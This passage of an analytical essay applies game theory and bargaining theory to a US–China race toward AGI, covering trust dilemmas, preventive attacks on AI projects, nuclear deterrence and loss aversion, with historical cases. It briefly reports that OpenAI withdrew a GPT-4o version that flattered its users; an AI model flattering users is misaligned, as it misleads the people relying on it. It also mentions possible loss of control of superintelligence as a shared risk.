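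The problem gets worse if each government knows how the other is thinking. A knows that B has also become more afraid of falling behind, so A should lower its estimate that B will hold back, and B should do the same. The fear of falling behind therefore makes each government less confident that the other will hold back, while raising the confidence it needs in order to hold back itself.

In general, let *L* be what a state loses by holding back when its rival races, compared with racing too, and let *G* be what it gains by holding back when its rival does, compared with racing alone. The threshold is *L* / (*L* + *G*). In the first version, *L* is 2 and *G* is 1, so the threshold is 2/3. In the second, *L* is 6 and the threshold rises to 6/7. Jervis similarly concluded from such games that cooperation is more likely when exploitation does the victim little harm and brings the exploiter little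 gain, and when each side expects the other to cooperate.

### Trust dilemma or prisoner's dilemma?

Game theorists call this kind of game a *trust dilemma*, or stag hunt, because each side wants to cooperate as long as the other does. If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, the game becomes a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. More trust does not help then, because a state certain of its rival's restraint would still race.

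Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence would be a trust dilemma. Some people think the United States must race because the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, but Katzke and Futerman argue that this advantage would make racing more dangerous. Racing would invite war and encourage developers to neglect control of a system that could defeat any army. Even a safe victory would give the few people in charge of the system enough power to end American democracy. They conclude that a rational government would prefer that nobody built superintelligence.

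Their illustrative payoffs are 10 each if both states hold back, 1 each if both race, 2 for a state that races alone and 0 for the one left behind. (Their table appears to swap the last two, but the intended order is clear from the text.) With these numbers, *L* is 1 and *G* is 8, so a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. They conclude that inspection could be good enough even if it were far from perfect.

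That depends on *L* being small, and a decisive military advantage would probably make it large. If the state left behind gets −100 instead of 0, the threshold rises to about 93%. Katzke and Futerman could answer that *L* is still small because a race would be almost as disastrous as a defeat. That will not persuade a leader who expects to survive a race but not a defeat.

In one of their own examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control, it will build, knowing that it may cause human extinction. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too.

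*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) first models the rivalry between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. Both economies grow fastest if the countries cooperate, but the game ends in mutual sabotage. The paper then adds AI "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and each makes the rivalry more unstable.

The result for repeated play is surprising, because players who expect to meet again can usually punish cheating. It may matter here that AGI arrives only once, as Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) point out in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, the game ends when AGI arrives. The steady profits of careful development can sustain cooperation while AGI seems far away, but they count for less as it gets closer.

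Abraham and her co-authors also best explain why the other two analyses differ. In their basic model, each state develops AGI either carefully or fast. The first to finish gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either goes fast, both lose *c*, which represents shared dangers such as misuse, war or loss of control. A careful state has a chance *x*, below one half, of finishing before a fast one. Going fast against a careful rival therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and a loss of *c*. The states face a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than the loss, and a trust dilemma if it is smaller.

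If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2, the gain is 24. A shared cost of 10 then produces a prisoner's dilemma, while a shared cost of 30 produces a trust dilemma. The payoffs imply that the confidence each state needs in the other in a trust dilemma is the gain divided by the cost, which is 24/30, or 80%, in this example. If the gap between winner and loser doubles, the prisoner's dilemma returns.

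Katzke and Futerman include the shared dangers from the start. Root adds cumulative risks, such as misalignment and proliferation, only in the final version of the model, where cooperation also becomes possible. The two analyses therefore differ more in what they include in the game than in how they think states reason. Katzke and Futerman also assume that states can choose not to build superintelligence. Abraham and her colleagues assume that somebody is certain to build AGI, so restraint in their model can make AGI safer but cannot prevent it.

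A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, expresses the dividing line as a probability of losing control. If losing control would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma once that probability passes 10%. In this model, how bad it would be to lose the race does not affect the dividing line, but it does affect how much the states need to trust each other. If the chance of losing control is 20% and losing the race is as bad as winning is good, each state needs to be 44% confident that the other will hold back. If losing the race is nine times as bad, each needs to be 80% confident.

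Agreement about the danger might therefore not be enough to stop a race. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, places Washington and Beijing in a "suicide region", where both understand that the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it first. The games show how this could happen, but there is little public evidence that either government believes strongly enough in both the danger of the technology and the danger of losing the race to act this way.

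### Would faster development help?

Sarah Kreps, arguing for faster development in a collection with colleagues, suggests a way to ease this fear. She compares the uncertain period before AGI to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's intentions and had crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. In her view, rival governments would need to see test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress, but companies would not have to publish everything.

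Kreps also expects AGI to be useful in a crisis. A government could use it to simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade, or how sanctions would affect both economies. If several countries' systems used shared methods, their leaders might at least expect similar consequences from the same move. She admits that such systems could amplify mistakes if leaders took their output as neutral truth.

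This argument depends mostly on openness, which in the two-player example could raise each state's confidence that the other was holding back. Speed alone would not do this, and a sudden acceleration looks very much like racing. Kreps recognises that openness has its own prisoner's dilemma, because a state that reveals its progress to a secretive rival may put itself at a disadvantage. She argues that states could open up in small steps that others can verify.

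Kreps's case for speed also depends on how far away AGI is. She assumes 15 to 30 years, which would leave a long period of ambiguity to shorten. Brundage predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is even roughly right, hurrying would shorten that period only slightly, and a great deal of safety work remains to be done.

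Brundage's evidence that competition leads to carelessness comes from companies. Some used to hold a finished model back for many months, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers a few days to a few weeks. Better testing methods could explain part of the change. But he argues that if they explained all of it, companies would catch more faults before release, and OpenAI would not have had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also had policies that let them relax safeguards if competitors did. This is good evidence about firms under commercial pressure but less direct evidence about armies, which adopt technology slowly, though Brundage expects competition to make delay intolerable for them too.

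He is particularly worried about a *flash war*, in which automated systems react to one another so quickly that a conflict escalates before anyone understands it. The name comes from the 2010 "flash crash" in the American stock market. More information about a rival's models might do little to prevent such a war if leaders had no time to use it.

Brundage reads the Cold War differently from Kreps, arguing that deterrence became fairly stable only after strategists spent years developing ideas such as mutually assured destruction and the two sides invested heavily in diplomacy and military talks. They set up a hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis showed them the danger of miscalculation. AI could change the balance within weeks or months, before governments had worked out anything comparable. Brundage has the better argument here, since the superpowers did not become safer by building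 weapons faster. But Kreps is right that slower development would not help much if it also became more secret. Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint and assurance instead of threats of preventive war.

Brundage also suggests that the United States and China might each want the other's AI to be secure, just as each would rather the other's nuclear weapons were well guarded. Neither wants terrorists or smaller states to steal its most powerful models. The two countries could test designs for secure chips together and publish the results. Stronger security measures would then be less alarming because each government would know what they were for, but it would still have to find out what its rival was building.

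## Why a state that expects to fall behind may act early

A state may still have reason to attack a rival's AI project even when it knows exactly what the rival is building. Even if Chinese inspectors could see everything inside the American AI companies, and Chinese leaders were sure that the United States had no current plan to use its AI against them, China might still expect to be much weaker in five years. It would then have to accept whatever a later American government chose to do.

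James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) argues that because war is costly, two states that know roughly how a war would end should both do better by agreeing to that result without fighting. It gives three reasons why they might fight anyway. Each may know things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and have reason to bluff. They may be unable to divide what they are quarrelling over. Or they may both prefer some bargain to war, but one of them can't be trusted to keep it.

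The last of these is the commitment problem. Even if the declining state trusts its rival's current leaders, it may fear that their successors might want more. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traces several kinds of war to this problem and shows that the danger comes from shifts in power that are both large and fast.

### A worked example

Two states divide something worth 1 every year, such as trade and influence in a region. If they fight, the war settles the division permanently. The declining state can expect a share *p1* if it fights now and a smaller share *p2* if it fights next year. Either way, it suffers a one-time loss of *c* from the war. A gain next year is worth *d* times the same gain today, so a share *p* every year forever is worth *p*/(1 − *d*).

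- Fighting now is worth *p1*/(1 − *d*) − *c*.
- Waiting is worth at most 1 + *d* × (the larger of 0 and *p2*/(1 − *d*) − *c*).

The 1 in the second line is the most the rising state can offer this year, which is everything. Next year it only has to offer what the declining state could get by fighting then. If the declining state would by then lose more from a war than it gained, the rising state doesn't have to offer anything.

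The table shows the results when *d* is 0.9 and *p1* is 0.5.

| Cost of war (*c*) | Fighting now | Waiting, if the share falls to 0.3 | Waiting, if the share falls to 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.8 | 4.15 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.35 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.45 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With these values, a state can do better by fighting only if its share will drop below about 0.44 in a single year, so a fall to 0.45 never justifies war, however small the losses from fighting. If its share will fall to 0.3, the state does better by fighting whenever its losses from war would be less than 4, or four years' worth of everything in dispute. The rising state would rather make concessions than fight, but it can offer at most one year's worth of the prize before the balance changes.

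The speed of a state's decline matters as much as its size. If its share falls from 0.5 to 0.3 in four equal yearly steps instead of one, it never has a reason to fight, because each year the rising state can concede enough to make up for the next step. The rising state may have to give up as much as 95% of what is in dispute in the first year, but it still does better than it would in a war.

Much therefore depends on how quickly advances in AI make a state more powerful. According to Rendall and colleagues, sceptics argue that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change an economy or an army. Others expect AI systems to speed up AI research so much that superintelligence follows AGI almost at once. AI would resemble the four-step decline if the sceptics are right, and governments would have time to bargain, but it could resemble the sudden decline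 if superintelligence arrives that quickly.

The example also assumes that the rising state has something to give. In an AI rivalry, the obvious compensation would be access to chips or models, but sharing either would shrink the lead the rising state hopes to gain. It could offer concessions on trade or territory instead. Rendall and colleagues mention another possibility, that AGI might help countries make binding commitments. That would address the underlying problem, but governments would need the help before AGI arrived, when they are deciding whether to wait for it.

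### What a delay is worth

War settles the matter permanently in this example, but hacking a data centre or destroying its transformers would settle much less. Leaving the bargaining aside, suppose the declining state will get 0.5 this year and 0.3 in every later year, once its rival's AI has arrived. An operation that permanently stopped the rival's programme would save it 0.2 a year from next year on, which is worth 0.2 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9), or 1.8. An operation that delayed the programme by two years would save it 0.2 × (0.9 + 0.81), or 0.34.

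The delay is worth less than a fifth as much as the permanent block. If the attacker loses 0.5 from reduced trade and retaliation, sabotage must cause a delay of at least four years to be worthwhile. Several past attacks on nuclear programmes only delayed them, and an AI developer that still has its researchers and a copy of its weights can start again once it gets more chips.

If sabotage only delays a rival, small, cheap operations make more sense than large ones. A government might reasonably spend a little on hacking that slows its rival for a year, but it would be absurd to launch an air raid for the same delay. The government might also repeat the hacking. In theory, sabotage every two years would block the rival permanently, but only if the rival never learned to protect itself.

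A government will fear AI most if it believes the technology can give one state a decisive strategic advantage. That belief also makes modest sabotage look most useful, because even a short delay becomes worth far more. If both states are within a year of gaining such an advantage, setting the rival back a few months could decide which gets there first, and the attacker would then save its whole future share of power.

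### RAND's assessment

RAND's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) is the most direct application of this theory to AI. It examines whether AGI could tempt states into war, either to secure its advantages for themselves or to deny them to rivals. The paper assumes rapid technical progress and studies its political effects. Its argument does not require superintelligence.

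This first version, a working paper, used three scenarios of how the pressure might lead to war and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It also found that a state seems more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. RAND's later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both findings but states the second in terms of preventive attacks rather than preventive wars. The difference matters because a state can attack a data centre without a war following, so a low probability of war does not mean that every kind of attack is equally unlikely.

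The later version lists four variables that shape the pressure to attack: the kind of power shift a government expects, how well the available means of prevention would work, what those means would cost, and whether the government thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable. Jack Clark (2025) quotes the list in full in *Import AI 430*. In the worked example, the first three variables correspond to the fall from *p1* to *p2*, the difference between a permanent block and a delay, and *c*.

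The example leaves out the fourth and assumes that the rising state will take whatever it can. RAND includes excessive demands as well as armed conflict under the fourth, so a government could feel pressure to act early without expecting an invasion. A government that trusts its rival has much less reason to attack, even if it expects a steep decline. The example therefore exaggerates the danger between states on good terms. It fits the United States and China better, though they too have a great deal of trade to lose.

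According to the historian Fritz Fischer, German leaders in 1914 wanted a war to stop Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first, which allowed them to present the war as defensive. A state can have a preventive motive for war even when the crisis seems to be about something else. If China and the United States ever fought over Taiwan, fear of falling behind in AI might be part of the reason even if neither government mentioned it.

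A declining state also seems more likely to act early if it hopes for a quick success. In *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?*, Dong Sun Lee compared twelve power shifts among great powers between 1860 and 1945. He argues that war is likely if the declining state has a manoeuvre strategy, which seeks a quick victory by disrupting the enemy's forces. A state with an attrition strategy, which has to wear the enemy down, tends to let the shift pass peacefully. This distinction predicted the outcome in a large majority of his cases.

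Lee's result rests on only twelve cases, and a government may choose a manoeuvre strategy because it already wants war. Still, the result fits the arithmetic, since a state that expects a short war expects a low *c*. A cyberattack or a single night of air strikes may appeal to a declining state for the same reason, whether or not either would work.

### What leaders believe about AGI

According to a passage that Clark quotes, a preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state's advantage to last. Espionage could weaken the belief that the advantage will last. If rivals can steal a model soon after its owner finishes it, they will be behind only temporarily, and few governments would risk war over that.

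Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks that advisers who convince government leaders that AI will transform the world may make an attack more likely, but that leaders will be unprepared if advisers keep quiet. In his view, the future of conflict over AI depends largely on whether leaders become "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced of the technology's enormous importance.

Keeping leaders uninformed about AGI looks worse than informing them. Companies that need investors will keep talking about AGI in public, and DeepSeek showed how quickly a complacent government can become alarmed. An official who has thought about AI for years may know that a new model takes time to change an army, but one who first takes AGI seriously during a crisis has had no chance to learn this.

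RAND's exercises with policy experts offer some evidence of how beliefs affect choices. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a scenario in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first state to develop it recommended a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures.

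The participants' advice also depended on how much time they thought they had. They looked at the same events but disagreed about how urgent the situation was, because they defined AGI differently. An exercise can't show what a president would do, and a more aggressive response need not be military. But the demand to skip normal procedures is worrying, because those procedures give officials a chance to ask whether the fear is justified.

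### Attacking to keep a lead

RAND's finding about monopolies makes sense if the state with AGI expects a rival to catch up. Such a state may be at the peak of its power for only a year or two, which gives it the same reason to act early as any other state in decline.

The worked example suggests why such a state might be even more willing to fight. Suppose a leader's share will fall from 0.8 to 0.6, the same 0.2 drop as before. Fighting now is worth 8 − *c*, where *c* is the losses from war, and it beats waiting whenever *c* is less than 7. For the state falling from 0.5 to 0.3, the threshold was 4. The leader would accept greater losses because it expects to gain more from winning.

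A state trying to prevent a rival's monopoly on AGI has to act on a forecast about a machine that nobody has built. A state that already has AGI can see how useful it is, and might use it to plan an attack. Its target would have no AGI with which to defend itself or retaliate.

However, a monopolist has other ways to stay ahead. It can keep improving its own systems, and if the first AGI speeds up research, its lead may grow without an attack. It also could not be sure which rival to attack, because several countries might be close behind. RAND's comparison is only relative, so an attack to preserve a monopoly can be the more likely of the two and still be improbable.

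*Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* (the paper's Spanish-language listing) distinguishes the same two situations: how American and Chinese leaders would respond if the other side seemed about to win the race, and how a state that had won would respond to challenges to its dominance. It then classifies the actions each might take to undermine an opponent's AI development.

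Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game in which teams play governments and AI companies, and governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The game's developers reported growing concern about this over time. Force in the game kills no one, so the game probably makes it look easier to use than it is. But the game shows that people who don't want war at the start can come to see it as their only remaining option.

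The United States and China could also each think it is the declining state, China because it has fewer chips and the United States because Chinese models are catching up. They can't both be right, but both could feel that waiting would leave them worse off.

### Acting on a suspicion

The discussion so far has assumed that the declining state knows what is coming. *Known Unknowns* (2014), by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, examines what happens when it doesn't. The paper studies power shifts that a state causes by investing in weapons, rather than those that come with economic growth.

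Debs and Monteiro found that peace should hold if a rising state's rival can see its military investment. The rising state knows that a large programme would provoke an attack, so it doesn't start one. If the investment is hard to see, the rising state may be tempted to build in secret and reveal the result when it is too late for its rival to stop it. The rival knows this and may attack without firm evidence of a programme. Debs and Monteiro's main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which inspectors found no active nuclear weapons programme.

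An attack can be worthwhile even when the evidence that a rival has a programme is weak. In the earlier figures, permanently blocking the programme was worth 1.8. If an attack that would achieve this would set the attacker back 0.5, attacking is worthwhile as long as the chance that the programme exists is above 0.5/1.8, or about 28%. A government could therefore think its rival was probably innocent and attack anyway. If the attack would work only half the time, the chance has to be above 56%. Debs and Monteiro reach the same conclusion, that better means of prevention make attacks on innocent states more likely.

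A state could hide a bid for artificial superintelligence (ASI) in a commercial data centre, but outsiders might still notice in time to respond. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that if AI advanced to superintelligence over months or years, China would probably notice and be able to respond. An unexpected algorithmic breakthrough could catch China off guard, but IAPS thinks such a breakthrough would be surprising, given how steady progress has been.

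Steady progress reduces the fear of a surprise without removing it, because a government would still have to judge which of many improvements was the start of something larger. Debs and Monteiro's theory also doesn't quite fit AI companies, which build AI to make money and may change military power as a by-product. The threat of an attack might stop a government from starting a weapons programme, but a company with billions of dollars at stake has reasons to continue that are unrelated to the rival state.

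### Would nuclear weapons prevent an attack?

The two leading AI powers can destroy each other, which should make *c* very large. In the original example, the declining state fights only if its expected cost is below 4. If a nuclear war would cost it 100, ten times the value of holding everything in dispute forever, an attack is worthwhile only if the chance of nuclear war is below 4%, even if the attack costs nothing else. Few governments could be confident that the risk was that low if they bombed a nuclear power's most valuable buildings.

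Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks that AGI would not change this basic situation. His reasons for doubting that a disarming strike could succeed also apply to missile defence, because a state that fears better defences can find other ways to deliver its weapons. If he is right, a state that loses the AI race will still be able to deter an invasion. That limits how much it can lose by falling behind, so it has less reason to gamble on war.

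Fearon is more worried that AGI could give individuals and small groups access to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, or help them turn a society against itself. Attacking another great power's data centres would be a poor remedy, because people could still misuse AI systems developed in the attacker's own country.

IAPS agrees that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence, because its owner would have to neutralise a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival realised what was happening and intervened. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, however, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani left open whether AI will undermine nuclear deterrence. They said that if it did, it could give one state an unrivalled ability to threaten and dominate its adversaries.

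Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a danger is not improbable just because it is hard to imagine. They point out that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, and suggest that humans guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them.

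The argument that nobody can predict what superintelligence will do is a fair warning against certainty, but it gives a government little to act on. It also counts equally against confident predictions that superintelligence will find every submarine. Fearon at least identifies the physical obstacles that superintelligence would have to overcome.

Their second reply is stronger. Even unfounded worries about a first strike could make states quick to use force in a crisis. The worked example assumed that the worst result of waiting was being left with nothing. Suppose the declining state instead fears, rightly or wrongly, a 10% chance that waiting will end in its destruction, a loss of 100, and expects to get nothing otherwise. Waiting is then worth 1 − 0.9 × 10, or −8. Fighting now is better as long as the expected losses from it are below 13, so the state would accept up to a 13% chance of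 nuclear war instead of 4%.

Such a state might still not attack. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons for doubt, including that cyberattacks or air strikes might not eliminate a rival's AI programme. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and think a government might do so again if it could see that its rival's leading AI systems were improving themselves explosively fast.

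The Cuban missile crisis is an imperfect parallel. The Soviet missiles were visible in photographs, and their purpose was clear. President Kennedy chose a naval blockade over the air strikes that some of his advisers wanted, and he privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. The case supports the claim that leaders will risk nuclear war to keep the balance of power from shifting against them, but it gives less support to the idea that they will begin with an attack.

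A government afraid for its deterrent has less drastic options than attacking. It can build more missiles or take the countermeasures that Fearon's argument relies on. Some options are still dangerous. Rendall and colleagues note that automating launch decisions might appeal to weaker states losing ground, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. Fear of a rival's AI could therefore raise the risk of nuclear war even if no one attacks a data centre.

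Fearon is probably more convincing about what AI can do, but Rendall and colleagues are more convincing about a crisis, when leaders have little time to check whether their fears are reasonable. In peacetime, the danger comes mainly from actions that a government thinks will stay below the level of war.

### Making it safer to wait

Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, sorts ways to avert attacks on AGI development into three groups. A state can protect its facilities so that an attack seems unlikely to succeed, threaten retaliation so that the attacker expects to lose too much, or offer reassurance and rewards so that peace seems worth keeping. In the example's terms, protection reduces what an attack achieves, threats raise *c*, and rewards raise the value of waiting.

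Threats of retaliation work badly against covert sabotage because, as Mueller notes, the victim of a cyberattack or an assassination may never be sure who was responsible, unlike the victim of an air raid. Protection works even when the attacker is unknown. RAND authors quoted by Clark recommend data centres that are "dispersed, hardened, and redundant", so that no single site is essential to the work.

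A rival that sees a developer starting to bury its data centres or scatter them across a continent may conclude that an attack that is possible this year will be impossible in three years, and so have another reason to act early. A developer can reduce this risk by spreading out its work from the beginning, before any state considers the largest site worth starting a war over.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a strategy for a state that may fall behind. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering an adversary's AI-enabled forces, whatever course the race takes. The strategy aims neither to win the race nor to slow it down. A country that could tolerate coming second would have less to fear from its rival's success. In the worked example, raising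 the lagging state's later share from 0.3 to 0.45 removed the case for war.

China could adopt the same approach. American officials would have some reason to welcome this, since China would have less cause to attack if it were confident of surviving an American lead. In practice they would find it hard to accept, because forces that can withstand an American advantage in AI may also be useful against Taiwan, and so could make China's neighbours less safe.

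## How losing influence in neighbouring states adds to the pressure

The declining state in the worked example compared what it could get by fighting with what it could get by waiting, without considering what it used to have. Real governments also care about what they have lost, so one that has just lost a friendly neighbour may take risks that expected decline alone would not justify.

### Why losses weigh more than gains

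In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published *prospect theory*, which describes how people choose between risky options. People judge a result as a gain or a loss relative to a *reference point*, usually what they have or think they are entitled to. They feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, a tendency called *loss aversion*. They also tend to prefer a sure gain to a gamble on a larger one, but will gamble to avoid a sure loss.

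Tversky and Kahneman later estimated from students' choices about money that a gain of *x* feels worth about *x* to the power 0.88, and that a loss of *x* feels 2.25 times as bad as the same gain feels good. Suppose a great power's influence over a neighbour has fallen from 100 to 60. It can accept this, or it can intervene, with an even chance of returning to 100 or dropping to 15. Intervening would leave it with 57.5 on average, so a government that cared only about its total influence would accept the loss.

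| Reference point | How accepting 60 feels | How intervening feels |
|---|---|---|
| 60, what it has now | 0 | −19.2 |
| 100, what it used to have | −57.8 | −56.1 |

Two governments that differ only in what they compare the present with make different choices. The one that has got used to 60 stays out, while the one that still feels entitled to 100 intervenes. (The figures leave out the theory's adjustment for how people misjudge probabilities.)

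Cabinets deciding whether to use their armies are in a very different situation from students choosing between small sums in an experiment. The reference point is a bigger problem, because a historian who knows that a leader gambled can nearly always find some earlier position that the leader might have been trying to recover. The theory explains the gamble only if there is separate evidence of what the leader thought he was losing.

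In *Power Politics and the Balance of Risk* (2004), the political scientist Jeffrey Taliaferro uses prospect theory to explain why great powers intervene in regions that pose no direct threat to their territory. He argues that leaders do this because they are averse to losing relative power, status or prestige. They often persist as losses mount, and will even take risks against other great powers to keep a failing intervention going. The Strategy Bridge's *Prospect Theory and the Problem of Strategy* (2017) describes the same tendency to put more into a losing venture instead of accepting the loss.

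Taliaferro's book *Balancing Risks* (2004) covers Germany in the Morocco crisis of 1905, Japan's decisions for war in 1940–41 and the United States in Korea. In the most extreme case, Japan's army had been stuck in China since 1937, and the United States cut off Japan's oil in 1941. Withdrawing from China might have restored the supply, but Japan's leaders chose to attack the United States, which had a far larger economy. They did so partly because they were running out of fuel and wanted to act before they got weaker.

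Vucic (2024), in *Geopolitical Ruptures*, connects loss aversion with contests over spheres of influence, the regions where a great power expects to have the main say. Many of these regions are next door, where a hostile government may also provide a base for hostile forces. This makes the role of loss aversion harder to test in neighbouring states than in distant ones, because it is difficult to tell whether a great power is reacting to lost influence or protecting its border.

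### Cuba, 1961–62

Before the 1959 revolution, American companies owned much of Cuba's sugar land and most of its utilities. Fidel Castro's government took over their property and turned to the Soviet Union. In April 1961 about 1,400 Cuban exiles trained by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs, and Castro's forces defeated them within three days. Cuba then had no weapons that could seriously threaten the United States, so the invasion fits Taliaferro's theory fairly well, although the island is only about 150 kilometres from Florida.

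In November 1961 President Kennedy tried to reverse the loss of Cuba by authorising Operation Mongoose, a covert programme of sabotage and propaganda meant to bring down Castro. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, later gave fear of another invasion as a reason for sending nuclear missiles to Cuba in 1962, though he also wanted to narrow the American lead in missiles. American efforts to regain influence in Cuba therefore contributed to a much greater threat from the island.

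Rendall and colleagues use the Cuban missile crisis as a precedent for risking nuclear war to deny a rival a decisive strategic advantage. But in White House recordings, Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, argued that the missiles did not change the strategic balance, although the military chiefs disagreed. Kennedy said he should perhaps have announced a month earlier that the United States didn't care about missiles in Cuba. However, he had publicly said that he would not tolerate them, and he thought that doing nothing would invite more danger.

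Prestige seems to have mattered to Kennedy at least as much as the missiles' military effect. But he settled for less influence in Cuba than the United States had once had. In return for the missiles' removal, he promised not to invade Cuba, and Castro stayed in power.

### Ukraine, 2013–22

In November 2013 Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, put off signing an agreement with the European Union after Russia restricted Ukrainian imports. Russia then offered him a $15 billion loan. Mass protests drove him from office in February 2014, and within days Russian troops were taking control of Crimea. Russia later backed an armed rebellion in eastern Ukraine and in February 2022 invaded the whole country.

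Moscow relied on trade and money while it had a cooperative president in Kyiv, and took territory once it had lost him. This sequence fits loss aversion, but there are at least three other explanations for what Russia did.

One explanation for Russia's attacks on Ukraine is that it feared for its own security. NATO declared in 2008 that Ukraine would one day join, and in December 2021 Russia demanded that the alliance rule this out. But when Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Ukrainian law barred the country from joining military alliances. Russia also did not attack Finland when it joined NATO in 2023, although this more than doubled the alliance's land border with Russia. Russia's army was busy in Ukraine by then, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that Ukraine mattered to Russia for reasons other than NATO.

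Imperial ambition explains more easily why Russia cared so much about Ukraine. In a 2021 essay, Vladimir Putin claimed that Russians and Ukrainians were one people. But he had held similar views for years, so they don't explain why he acted when he did.

Putin may also have feared for his own rule, since a democratic and prosperous Ukraine could encourage Russians to demand democracy too. This explanation is more persuasive for 2014, two years after large protests in Moscow, than for 2022, when he had already jailed his best-known opponent. Loss aversion is compatible with all of these explanations, because it helps explain how much risk Putin would accept, while they concern what he was afraid of losing.

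Bradley Smith's *Commitment problems and Russia's invasion of Ukraine* and Scott Wolford's *The bargaining framework and Russia's invasion of Ukraine*, both in a 2024 issue of *Conflict Management and Peace Science*, analyse the invasion using Fearon's bargaining theory. A commitment problem is easy to see on both sides. Western training and weapons were making Ukraine's army stronger, and no promise from Kyiv could stop a later government from using that army to retake lost territory. Ukraine had little reason to think that concessions would satisfy Russia, which had promised in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders and then annexed Crimea.

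The 2022 invasion can't show whether a commitment problem or loss aversion mattered more, because Russia had reason to fight both over what it expected to lose later and over what it had already lost. Its actions in the following months are slightly more informative. After failing to take Kyiv, Russia called up 300,000 reservists and declared four more Ukrainian provinces part of its territory. Taliaferro's theory predicts this, but a leader who was not loss-averse and thought Ukraine would only get stronger might have done the same.

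Lost influence was very probably part of Russia's motive for going to war, but people outside the Kremlin cannot know how large a part. The war would also be a poor basis for predicting what Russia will do about a data centre.

### South Korea, 2016–17

The closest precedent for AI is the dispute over THAAD, an American system for shooting down ballistic missiles. In July 2016 South Korea and the United States announced that they would station it in South Korea, saying it was for defence against the North. Beijing objected that the system's radar could reach deep into China and help the Americans track Chinese missiles, which would weaken China's nuclear deterrent.

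China had also been courting South Korea. President Park Geun-hye had attended a military parade in Beijing only ten months earlier as one of Xi Jinping's most prominent guests, so Chinese officials could see the decision as a loss of influence as well as a military problem.

China responded with economic pressure. Chinese travel agencies stopped selling group tours to South Korea, and the number of Chinese visitors fell from about 8 million in 2016 to about 4 million in 2017. Chinese authorities also closed dozens of shops belonging to Lotte, the South Korean company that had provided the land for THAAD, citing fire-safety rules. Because Beijing never admitted to imposing sanctions, it could later relax them without publicly backing down.

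In October 2017 South Korea said it was not considering more THAAD batteries, would not join the American missile-defence network and would not turn its security cooperation with the United States and Japan into an alliance. The pressure failed to compel South Korea to remove the radar, but it may have deterred further steps.

China took no great risk, so the dispute only weakly supports Taliaferro's claims about risk. It better illustrates how a technology placed in a neighbouring country can cause trouble. The radar could serve both its stated purpose and the one China feared, and South Korea could not easily prove that the Americans would use it only for the first. A data centre run by a foreign company in a neighbouring country raises much the same problem.

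In these cases, the United States, Russia and China each acted mainly against the neighbouring state, and none attacked the rival great power's homeland. If lost influence leads to action against AI, the countries between the great powers are likely to be affected first. Iran's strikes on American-owned data centres in neighbouring Gulf states fit this pattern.

### Taiwan's chips

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and Beijing regards the island as part of China. If Beijing's reference point is a China that includes Taiwan, the present situation already counts as a loss, and the theory suggests that Chinese leaders should be willing to take risks to end it. Yet they have lived with it since 1949, decades before Taiwan's main chipmaker, TSMC, was founded in 1987, so AI did not create the dispute.

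American export controls could change what each side would lose in a war over Taiwan, because they already keep most of the best Taiwanese-made AI chips from Chinese companies. A war that stopped chip production there would hurt American AI developers more than Chinese ones, at least at the frontier. China would still suffer badly, since its factories use large numbers of Taiwan's other chips, but it has less to lose in AI than it would without the controls.

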